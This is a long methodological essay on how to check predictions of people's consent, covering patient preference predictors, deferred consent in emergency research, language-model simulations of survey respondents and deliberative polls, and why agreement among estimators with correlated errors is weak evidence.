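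In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend personalised preference prediction but say they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They agree that nobody can fully validate a predictor for people who have lost the ability to decide, but nobody can fully validate relatives' predictions for them either. They suggest comparing all the available methods on the same cases. Researchers could also study patients who are about to lose capacity, comparing predictions made from older data with what the patients say shortly before losing it and after any recovery. This would bring the test much closer to the real decision, but it would leave out patients who never recovered and whom nobody had asked in time.

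### When the answer key is itself mistaken

Most of these tests count a prediction as correct if it matches what the patient said while competent. The patient did actually agree or refuse, but only in response to an imagined situation, which they often knew little about. A predictor can therefore get a perfect score without estimating fully informed consent.

The difference can be large for decisions about CPR. Meier and colleagues asked older people in Switzerland how likely a 70-year-old was to leave hospital alive after being given CPR outside a hospital. The true figure is below 8 percent, but only 9.3 percent of people chose the correct range, 0 to 25 percent. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR for themselves than otherwise similar people who didn't. This doesn't prove that knowledge caused the refusals, because people who have thought about dying may be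 both better informed and less keen on resuscitation.

A randomized trial gives better evidence. In *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making in Code Status Discussions*, Becker, Gross and colleagues (2025) studied 2,663 patients in six Swiss hospitals. They randomly chose which of 206 junior doctors learned a new way to discuss resuscitation, using a checklist, pictures of a patient receiving CPR and of another on a ventilator, and a graph of realistic outcomes. Of the patients whose doctors learned this method, 50.0 percent decided against resuscitation, compared with 37.2 percent of the patients who had the usual conversation.

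Even a predictor that was always right about what patients would say after the usual conversation would make mistakes about patients who had the better conversation. It would predict that 37.2 percent of them refused CPR, when 50.0 percent did. It would be wrong about at least 12.8 percent of them, and more if the better conversation also persuaded some people to accept CPR. Improving its predictions of what patients say after the usual conversation would not help, because those are already correct.

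The patients who had the better conversation weren't fully informed either. They averaged 4.0 out of 6 on a test of knowledge about resuscitation, while the others averaged 3.2. The pictures may also have changed some patients' minds by frightening them. The patients who had the better conversation reported slightly more pressure, though both groups rated it below 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The trial compared whole packages, so it doesn't show how much of the difference in choices came from the facts.

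Researchers could partly solve this problem by carefully explaining CPR to survey participants, checking that they understood it, and training the predictor on the choices they made afterwards. The predictor would then estimate modestly informed consent, and researchers could test it by giving new participants the same explanation and comparing their choices with its predictions. This seems well worth doing for CPR, since a half-hour conversation can cover most of what a patient needs to know.

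### A correct prediction is not a decision

Funer and Hempeler think that acting on a prediction of a patient's choice respects her less than acting on instructions she wrote herself, even if the prediction is right and she was well informed. One of their reasons is that written instructions are direct evidence of what she wanted, while a prediction is an inference. That advantage would shrink as predictors improved, and it might disappear if the instructions were old or vague.

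Their other reason would hold no matter how accurate the predictor became. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that written instructions are "*performative*, not merely evidentiary". A patient who writes them is making a decision, not just leaving evidence of what she would have decided. Similarly, a man may know exactly how his wife will vote, but he can't cast her ballot. This argument is close to Dworkin's point about hypothetical contracts and to what Enoch calls sovereignty.

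Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy takes more than satisfying preferences, and they would put a patient's own instructions first. Their proposal is for patients who left none. Any decision for such a patient relies on a guess, so the objection gives no reason to prefer a less accurate one. That seems right, but two of their critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, argue that respect also requires understanding the patient's reasons, which takes the kind of experience of the patient that relatives have. A husband who refuses a treatment for his wife because she nursed her own mother through it is at least responding to her life, even if the computer would have given the same answer.

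Only some patients would care about this. A woman might prefer her husband to decide even if she knew that a computer would predict her choice more accurately. She might think that he has to live with the result, or she might trust him. Doctors can find out who she wants to decide by asking her while she is well.

The P4 would avoid much of the dispute if it drafted a patient's instructions while she could still correct them, a modification that Earp and colleagues credit to Ballantyne and Style. Each correction would show where the model had been wrong, and her signature would turn the remaining predictions into her own decisions. People often sign documents they haven't read, so her signature would count for less if she hadn't read the draft carefully. An AI that estimated what citizens would accept could publish a draft for them to correct in the same way.

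### Enrolling patients first

In an emergency there may not even be time to find a relative. Somebody whose heart has stopped can't agree to join a trial of a new treatment, and the treatment may be useless half an hour later. Many researchers therefore use deferred consent, in which they enroll the patient first and ask the patient or a representative later. *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research* (2026) says researchers must follow criteria that an ethics committee has reviewed. Fitzpatrick, Wood and Shepherd (2022), in *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, note that opinions about the practice differ widely.

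One example is *Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research* (2026), which covers two studies of patients with conditions such as cardiac arrest and injuries from assaults or car crashes. The researchers needed scans immediately to assess the patients' prospects, so they scanned patients first and asked for consent within seven days. Of 291 eligible patients, 252 consented themselves or through a representative, and five families refused. The researchers could not reach anybody for the other 34 despite repeated attempts, and the ethics board waived the consent requirement for them.

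Among the 257 cases in which somebody answered, 98.1 percent said yes. The approval rate for all 291 cases could be anywhere from 86.6 percent (252 of 291), if all 34 missing answers would have been refusals, to 98.3 percent (286 of 291), if all would have been approvals. As with citizens who drop out of a survey, only an assumption about the missing people can narrow the range. Approval is high even at the lowest possible rate, so the missing answers matter little here.

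Missing replies matter more when fewer people respond. The INCEPTION trial compared ordinary CPR for cardiac arrest outside hospital with a method in which a machine takes over the circulation. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (2026) reports that 81.3 percent of those who answered a later survey were positive about enrolling people without prior consent, and that three respondents, or 9.4 percent, disagreed. These percentages imply 32 respondents, of whom 26 were positive. If the researchers had invited 100 people, a hypothetical number, the share of those invited who were positive could have been anywhere from 26 to 94 percent. The 81.3 percent figure would describe only those who replied.

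Approval also varies widely between trials. *Informed consent in critically ill adults participating to a randomized trial* lists two French trials of patients with prolonged seizures that used very similar consent procedures. In both, researchers asked a relative or, if none was available, got authorization from an emergency physician, and later asked the patient for written consent. One trial recorded refusals or withdrawals for 2 of 270 participants, and the other for 47 of 203, or 23.2 percent. A doctor who had used the first trial to predict consent in the second would have greatly underestimated refusals and withdrawals.

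When people can answer in time, their later approval is a weak reason for not asking first. *Alternative consent methods used in the multinational, pragmatic, randomised clinical trial SafeBoosC-III* describes a trial that enrolled 504 extremely premature babies by deferred consent. The parents of 18 of these babies, about 4 percent, then said no. Of 1,082 babies whose parents had agreed beforehand, three left the trial because their parents withdrew. The second group excludes parents who refused beforehand, so the comparison doesn't show that asking later makes parents angrier. But for 18 families, the researchers had already done something the parents did not want. In Denmark, the ethics board didn't allow deferred consent, since parents are generally able to decide even just after such a birth.

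### What a later yes can show

Even a complete set of answers would be hard to interpret, partly because many would come from relatives rather than patients. In the study of emergency scans, about a third of the patients died in hospital. Spouses and partners gave 35.8 percent of the consents, the largest share, and other relatives gave many of the rest. A wife who consents for her unconscious husband is making another substituted judgment, so her answer can't independently confirm that he would have agreed. Patients who survived to leave hospital were also more likely to have consent on record. Only five families refused, so in most cases without consent, nobody had answered.

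The later question also differs from the one the researchers would have asked beforehand. The scan can't be undone, so deferred consent covers whether the patient stays in the study and whether researchers may use the data. A patient might agree to both and still think the researchers should have asked first. He has little to lose by saying yes now, especially if the scan did him no harm. Researchers could ask separately whether he is willing to continue and whether he minds that they enrolled him without asking.

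A patient's answer may also depend on how things turned out. Suppose that two patients receive the same risky drug for the same reasons, and one recovers while the other loses her sight. If he approves of having been enrolled and she doesn't, they may be judging their luck, since the decision to enroll them was equally reasonable in both cases. *Dual thrombolytic therapy with mutant pro-urokinase and small bolus alteplase*, the plan for a stroke trial, allows for this possibility. The researchers must delete the record of any patient who refuses consent, and patients who suffered serious harm may be more likely to refuse, which could make the drug look safer than it is. The researchers therefore keep an anonymous register of deaths and brain bleeds among all participants.

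The INCEPTION survey provides some evidence, though limited, that not every approval comes from gratitude for a good result. Its researchers had expected bereaved relatives to be more critical than survivors, but found that they weren't. With 32 respondents in all, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024) warns that interviews with survivors introduce hindsight bias, and none of the prediction studies it covers had adjusted for that bias.

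The hardest problem arises when illness or treatment changes what a patient values. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without having it and also changes what you care about. Becoming a parent is one of her main examples. People can't know beforehand what it will be like to love their own child, and afterwards they may want things they would once have found dull.

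Imagine a violinist, Ines, who has always told her husband that she would rather die than live without the use of her hands. A crash leaves her unconscious, and her doctors save her life with an operation that leaves her unable to use either hand. A year later she teaches, enjoys her students, and says she is glad that they operated. Her approval is real, but it doesn't show that she would have consented on the day of the crash. Her husband predicted that she would refuse. He may have been right, but a study that compared his prediction with her later answer would count it as wrong.

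Her later answer could be better evidence of what she would have wanted with full information. She may have expected constant pain and had none, or never imagined that teaching could be so absorbing. But she may instead have stopped caring about performing, which used to matter to her more than anything else. In that case her values have changed since the crash, and Rosati's worry about whether an improved self still speaks for the original one applies to two stages of an actual life. Earp and colleagues mention this possibility when they explain why a recovered patient's answer can't fully validate a prediction.

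If the doctors had followed Ines's stated wish, she would have died and nobody could have asked her about the decision. Asking survivors whether they are glad to be alive can therefore show that some treatments were unwelcome, but it cannot identify patients who were allowed to die and would later have been glad of treatment.

Researchers can more easily tell new knowledge from new values if they also interview people beforehand. Suppose an AI took over a city's budget and correctly predicted that 80 percent of residents would approve after a year. To find out whether residents had learned something or had come to value different things, researchers would have to interview them both before the year began and at the end. A resident who had expected the AI to cut the libraries, and then found that it hadn't, would have changed her mind because of a fact. A resident who no longer cared about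 libraries would be a harder case, and she might not remember ever having cared about them.

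## AI simulations of people and what agreement between estimates shows

Researchers can interview a city's residents before and after an AI takes over the budget, but they cannot interview people who have reflected for fifty years. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can simulate answers from Nora as she is today or as she would be after fifty years of study. Researchers can compare only the answers for present-day Nora with what a real person says, so the evidence about these simulations comes almost entirely from people as they are now.

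### Scoring a simulation against people who change their answers

Much of the later research responds to *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, each of whom spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and opinions. The participants then took a personality test and filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about politics, religion and family. They also played economic games for real money. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and had it predict that person's answers.

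Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again and gave the same survey answer only 79.5 percent of the time. Some had presumably changed their minds, and others may have been unsure or careless. It would be unfair to penalize a simulation for missing answers that the person didn't repeat, so Park and colleagues divided its accuracy by people's own consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives the original result as 85 percent on this scale, compared with about 70 percent for simulations given only demographic facts such as age and race. The share of answers that matched was therefore lower than 85 percent.

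Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. The right-hand column divides each result by 79.5 percent.

| Method | Survey answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the most common answer | 59.3% | 74.6% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76.0% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87.3% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 91.6% |
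| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The scaling is reasonable, but it also makes methods that use no information about the person look better than they are. Always guessing the most common answer would score nearly 75 percent. As with the models that predict patients' wishes, the useful comparison is with that simple rule. The best simulation beats it by 13.5 points before scaling, which is a real gain.

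Scaled scores can also exceed 100 percent. Suppose a man says yes to some question nine times out of ten, depending on his mood. Two of his answers will match 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A simulation that always says yes will match him 90 percent of the time, so its scaled score will be about 110 percent (0.9 / 0.82).

Scaling also sets aside changes in a person's own answers, which matter for consent. If Nora accepts government by an AI this week and refuses it in two weeks, a wrong prediction of her answer may not reflect a flaw in the simulation. But a government that wanted her consent would still have a problem that better prediction wouldn't solve.

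The content of the interviews helps explain the simulations' success. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. In the economic games, where people had money at stake, the interviews didn't help, and none of the simulations predicted people's choices better than guessing the average choice in each game.

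### Twins built from five hundred answers

A harder test is to ask the simulation about things it has little information on. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models each supplied with one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. In 19 new studies, the real people and their twins answered the same new questions, which covered 164 outcomes such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

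Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by the distance between a person's answer and her simulated twin's. If she chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin's answer is 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. Simulations given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, which is statistically indistinguishable, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. So nearly all of the accuracy came from predicting how people in general respond.

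The twins were somewhat better than demographic simulations at capturing differences between people. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20, compared with about 0.15 for demographic simulations. Both are weak, since 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Park and colleagues had originally reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. Almost any model would predict that Americans like dogs more than taxes, so it would rate dogs high and taxes low for everyone. That would produce a high correlation for each person even if the model's predictions were the same for every person.

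The rerun gives a better reason to think that rich information helps. Simulations built from demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation 75 percent of the time and with the person only 61 percent. When the model also had the person's interview and survey answers, it agreed with the generic simulation 64 percent of the time and with the person 73 percent. The best current simulations seem to capture something about individuals, at least on standard survey questions.

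How accurately language models predict a person's answers depends heavily on the subject. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave models some of a Taiwanese voter's survey answers and had them predict the same voter's answers to different questions. The models were right 52 percent of the time overall, with accuracy ranging from 67 percent on attitudes toward the parties to 23 percent on sovereignty. Questions about Taiwan's sovereignty are about as close as ordinary surveys get to the question of who should govern, so the low figure is discouraging for anyone who hopes to simulate consent to being governed by an AI.

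### Averages without individuals

Claims about a mandate are usually about a whole population, so errors about individuals may not matter if they cancel out. The best evidence that they might is in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They used GPT-4 to simulate samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments, which typically measure how a message or a piece of information changes people's answers. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as that of human forecasters.

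That shows the model could identify which messages would have large effects, but a correlation can be high even when every predicted size is wrong. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, the effects in the best simulations correlated at 0.92 with the real effects but were typically about five times too large. If a message really raised support for a proposal by 2 points, a simulation with the same error would predict a rise of 10 points, and could therefore wrongly predict majority support.

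A model can also get averages roughly right without representing individuals. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated respondents to a survey of 30 European countries. Given only a respondent's age, birth year and gender, the models produced country averages that had essentially no relationship to the real ones. Adding the country's name raised the typical correlation to 0.52, but adding more facts about the person brought no consistent improvement. Predictions of how individuals differed within a country stayed close to useless. The models appear to have applied the same assumptions about a country to everyone in it. Averaging the survey results of neighboring countries, with no AI, gave more accurate figures. Wang tested only two small models, so larger ones may do better.

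The averages from the digital twins were not very accurate either. Peng and colleagues calculated that a survey of roughly ten real people would have produced an average as close to the truth.

An estimate of consent must include how many people would refuse, so an average is not enough. Simulated people tend to agree with one another too much. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had a model answer policy questions as 640 different Koreans. All 640 preferred promoting flexible work for parents to raising the cap on parental-leave pay, compared with 61 percent of real Koreans. On a question about housing, 98 percent of the simulated people chose the same option, compared with 53 percent of the real ones. A government that relied on such a simulation could report unanimous consent to a policy that two fifths of the population opposed.

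### Simulated deliberation

Idealized consent depends on how people would change their minds, which is harder to simulate than their present opinions. A simulation that matches present opinions therefore still has to be tested on how well it predicts changes. Deliberative polls offer a way to do this because they measure people's opinions before and after they learn about and discuss an issue.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used the records of the 526 voters in the Dallas poll to have five language models answer as those voters before and after receiving balanced briefings. The clearest failures were on questions about the opposing party, such as whether its supporters think clearly. On a scale from 0 to 10, the real voters' hostility fell by 0.21 points, while that of GPT-5.1's simulated voters rose by 0.50. With three other models, hostility fell five to seven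 times as much as it did among the real voters, and with the fifth it hardly changed.

Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility toward the other party fell by 0.75 points in both models they tried this with, so an argument about politics can't have caused that change.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models were given only briefings, while the voters also spent a weekend talking to their opponents. Information alone seems to change people's opinions very little, so the model whose answers hardly changed may have correctly predicted how people would respond to a booklet alone, but this doesn't explain the other four models' errors.

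Jang and colleagues simulated the discussion too. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. At the start, 57.0 percent of the participants who took a side wanted to resume construction, compared with 59.3 percent after studying the issue and 59.2 percent after three days of deliberation. The researchers built 498 simulated participants from the records of real respondents, gave them summaries of the arguments, and had them debate in groups of six. With one model, support for resuming construction fell from 63 to 45 percent during the debates, while support among the real participants barely changed.

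The debates themselves seem to explain little of the change in opinions. When each simulated participant saw only its own earlier statements, the final results were within 9 points of those after debate. The models also gave less weight to an argument when it was labeled as a fellow participant's than when it had no label. When the label said the argument was the participant's own earlier statement, at least 81 percent of simulated participants switched sides to agree with it. A transcript of such a debate would therefore not show why opinions changed, even if the participants appeared to persuade one another.

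These simulated participants had only five characteristics each, such as their age and occupation. Simulations based on two-hour interviews might have been better, as they were for current opinions.

The results of both polls were public before the models ran, so they may have been in the training data. When asked directly, all six of Jang and colleagues' models correctly named the side that had won in Korea, though hiding the name of the plant didn't improve their simulations. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a model predicted the final opinions in a deliberative poll before researchers measured them. Organizers could run one with little extra work by giving a model the participants' first questionnaires, sealing its predictions, and opening them after the weekend. For comparison, they should also score the prediction that nobody will change their mind, which would have been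 off by only 2 points in Korea but by 41 points for Democrats' support of the savings bond in Dallas.

### Contradictions that need no answer key

There is no record of what people would decide after fifty years of reflection, so an estimate of it can't be compared with a correct answer. The simplest check that doesn't need one is to look for contradictions. Suppose an AI estimates that 80 percent of people would accept being governed by it on reflection but, when asked separately how many would refuse, estimates 35 percent. The two figures should add up to 100 but add up to 115, so at least one of them is off by 7.5 points or more.

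Many such checks are possible. For example, the share of people who would accept an AI both with and without an off switch can't be larger than the share who would accept it with one. Forecasts also have to be consistent over time. If the AI estimates 80 percent now but predicts that next year's surveys will raise its estimate to 85 percent, it should estimate 85 percent already, because its current estimate should include any change it can predict.

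Rewording a question is another check. On some survey questions, Wang's models ranked the countries backwards when the answer scale showed only numbers, and in the right order when words explained what the two ends meant. Someone without survey data could have compared the two rankings and seen that one must be wrong.

Passing these tests is much weaker evidence. Yudkowsky's potted plant in a steady wind would be perfectly consistent. An AI can also remove a contradiction without becoming more accurate. If 30 percent of people would actually accept and 70 percent would refuse, changing the estimates from 80 percent accepting and 35 percent refusing to 80 and 20 makes them add up to 100 but makes the second one less accurate.

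### Three estimators and a shared flaw

It seems more impressive when several estimators agree. Suppose three estimators answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a majority of the idealized population would accept a proposal. The two answers initially seem equally likely, and each estimator is right 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is correct. How much should we trust the estimators if they all agree?

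If their errors are independent, one estimator's being wrong makes the others no more likely to be wrong. All three are then right in 0.8³, or 51.2 percent, of cases, and all three are wrong in 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. They are unanimous in 52 percent of cases, so the chance that a unanimous answer is right is

0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) ≈ 98.5%.

Now suppose the three estimators share a flaw that makes them all wrong in 15 percent of cases. For example, they may all have learned from books whose authors assumed that educated people like expert rule. Each estimator is still right 80 percent of the time overall, so it must be right in 80/85, or about 94.1 percent, of the other cases. If the remaining errors are independent, all three are right in 0.85 × 0.941³, or 70.9 percent, of all cases and wrong in just over 15 percent.

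| | Independent errors | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 70.9% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| They disagree | 48.0% | 14.1% |
| Chance of being right when unanimous | 98.5% | 82.5% |

When the three estimators share the flaw, their unanimous answers are right about 82.5 percent of the time, hardly better than the 80 percent for one estimator alone.

Adding more estimators with the same flaw makes unanimity less reliable. If ten estimators all agree, they are right only about 76 percent of the time. Ten estimators who make occasional mistakes of their own will often produce at least one dissenter, so unanimity makes it more likely that the flaw is at work. A two-to-one split among the original three would be more reliable than unanimity. The flaw always produces unanimity, so a split shows that it is absent, and the majority is then right 94 percent of the time.

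### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. In one collection, 71 models answered questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

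Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Agreement among several of the best available models is therefore weaker evidence that an estimate is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

Kim and colleagues also used models to grade one another. A model grading a weaker model overestimated the weaker model's accuracy, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. An AI that audits another AI's estimate of consent could likewise approve a wrong estimate because it would have made the same mistake.

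Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but without the answer key, nobody could have told which model to rely on for a given question, or even which was best overall.

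The most extreme cases come from *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024). Out of more than 12,000 questions, there were 160 that all 37 models got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six more, 36 of them did. A few of these may be errors in the answer key rather than in the models. If so, the models agreed on the right answer in those cases, and their agreement alone could not distinguish them from shared errors.

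### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Doctors often have to judge a diagnostic test without a perfect test to compare it with. In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that two imperfect tests, given to two groups of people, can be enough. Suppose everyone in two towns takes two tests for an infection. In each town, doctors record the share of people who are positive on both tests, on only the first, on only the second, and on neither. These four shares add up to 100 percent, so each town supplies three independent numbers, or six in total.

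There are also six unknowns. These are the share of people infected in each town, each test's chance of detecting an infection, and each test's chance of a false alarm. If *p* is the share infected in one town, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two tests' chances of detection, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are their chances of a false alarm, then

share positive on both = *p* *a*₁ *a*₂ + (1 − *p*) *b*₁ *b*₂.

Similar equations hold for the other shares and the other town. With six equations and six unknowns, the doctors can solve for every unknown, including how accurate each test is.

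The method works only if the towns have different infection rates and each test is equally accurate in both towns. The equations also have a second solution, in which the infected and healthy groups are swapped, so the doctors must assume that the tests are better than chance. Most importantly, the tests' errors must be independent among infected people and among healthy people, because the equation multiplies *a*₁ by *a*₂ and *b*₁ by *b*₂. If both tests react to the same harmless protein, their false alarms will coincide and the calculation will give wrong answers.

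For idealized consent, the estimators would correspond to the tests, and the proposals that people would accept on reflection would correspond to the infected patients. The two towns could be two batches of proposals, such as modest reforms and radical changes. But an estimator is likely to be more accurate about modest reforms, because people's present views are a better guide to what they would accept on reflection. Assuming equal accuracy on both batches would be a version of the transfer assumption.

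The independence assumption can fail without any sign of it in the data. With three tests, the same approach needs only one town, so one could apply it to the three estimators with the shared flaw. They all agree on about 86 percent of questions, and each is equally often the one that disagrees with the other two. Three independent estimators that were each right 95 percent of the time would produce exactly the same pattern of yes and no answers. Applying the method would therefore give the flawed estimators an accuracy of 95 percent, although their true accuracy is 80 percent, and would imply that their unanimous answers were almost never wrong. Collecting a million more answers would make these results more precise but would not correct them.

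Allowing for correlated errors makes the model more realistic, but it also adds unknowns, and researchers need more data or further assumptions to solve for them. Biologists may know which proteins a medical test reacts to, but nobody has comparable knowledge of why estimators of idealized consent would be wrong.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

The methods so far take the estimators' answers as given. Another method, peer prediction, tries to improve the answers by scoring each person's report against other people's reports and paying people based on their scores. It can be used even when nobody will ever know the truth.

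Suppose Ann and Ben each study an AI's estimate of consent and judge it sound or unsound. Both judgments are equally common, and honest judgments match 70 percent of the time. If Ann says "sound", the organizers treat this as a 70 percent forecast that Ben will say "sound" and give her a Brier score, where lower is better. She gets 0.09 if he does and 0.49 if he doesn't. If she really thinks that the estimate is sound, her average score for saying so is

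0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If she lies, it is 0.37. So Ann does best by being honest, provided that Ben is honest too.

But if they both say "sound" every time without reading anything, they each score 0.09, much more than they would by answering honestly. A good scheme must discourage this. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, also asks people to predict how others will answer, and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If everyone says "sound" and everyone predicted that, nobody gets a bonus.

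Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 schemes of this general kind and concluded that the evidence for them is too weak to recommend using them yet. Many are so complicated that people don't understand how honest answers would earn them more, so the reward can't encourage honesty. The simplest schemes pay people for matching others' answers, which encourages them to say what they expect others to say. For example, someone who recognizes an animal as an Iberian lynx has a better chance of being paid if they write "lynx", because others are more likely to write that.

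Lehmann describes an experiment with promising results, in which Karger and colleagues studied 1,284 people and paid some of them more if they came close to the predictions of a team of proven forecasters. Those people forecast more accurately than people who were simply asked for their opinion, which the researchers could establish because the true answers later became known. They may have done well because they assumed that proven forecasters would be close to the truth, but there are no proven forecasters of idealized consent.

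Even a scheme that worked perfectly would only get Ann and Ben to say what they think. If they had both learned about human nature from the same mistaken book, their honest judgments would match and both would be paid.

### What a disagreement can show

Learning something from a disagreement requires far fewer assumptions than learning something from agreement. If one AI estimates that a majority would accept a proposal and another estimates that a majority would refuse it, and both are answering the same question, at least one is wrong. This is true regardless of how accurate they are or whether their errors are correlated.

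In the Korean simulations, the six models' estimates of support for resuming construction ranged from 29 to 89 percent at the start. Even someone who knew nothing about the real participants could have worked out from this 60-point spread that at least one model was off by 30 points or more. The true figure was 57 percent, so the worst estimate was off by 32 points.

After the simulated debates, the estimates of support for resuming construction ranged from 31 to 49 percent. All six models, from four different companies, now produced a majority against it, but 59 percent of the real participants were in favor. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrank from 60 points to 19, while the average error stayed at about 17 or 18 points.

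Disagreement can discredit an estimate more readily than agreement can confirm it. If two estimates contradict each other, at least one is wrong, whatever the cause. Agreement is good evidence only if the estimators would probably not have made the same mistake, and the most direct way to find that out is to compare their estimates with correct answers.

Disagreement can be misused too. An opponent of AI government could commission an estimator that always predicts refusal, and it would contradict every favorable estimate. A dissenting estimate should therefore count against the others only if its method is about as accurate as theirs on questions whose answers people can check. Disagreement between two good estimators also doesn't show which of them is wrong. Both may be right if they assumed different reflection paths, in which case their disagreement discredits the claim that there is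 a single answer.

Agreement is stronger evidence when the estimators have less in common. If the shared flaw affected 5 percent of cases instead of 15, and each estimator were still right 80 percent of the time, their unanimous answers would be right about 91 percent of the time. A deliberative poll, a language model and a team of historians would probably share fewer flaws than three language models, and their agreement would be even stronger evidence if some of the people involved had hoped for the opposite result. But all three could share present-day assumptions that long reflection might overturn, and nobody knows whether those assumptions would make them all wrong together in 5 percent of cases or in 50.
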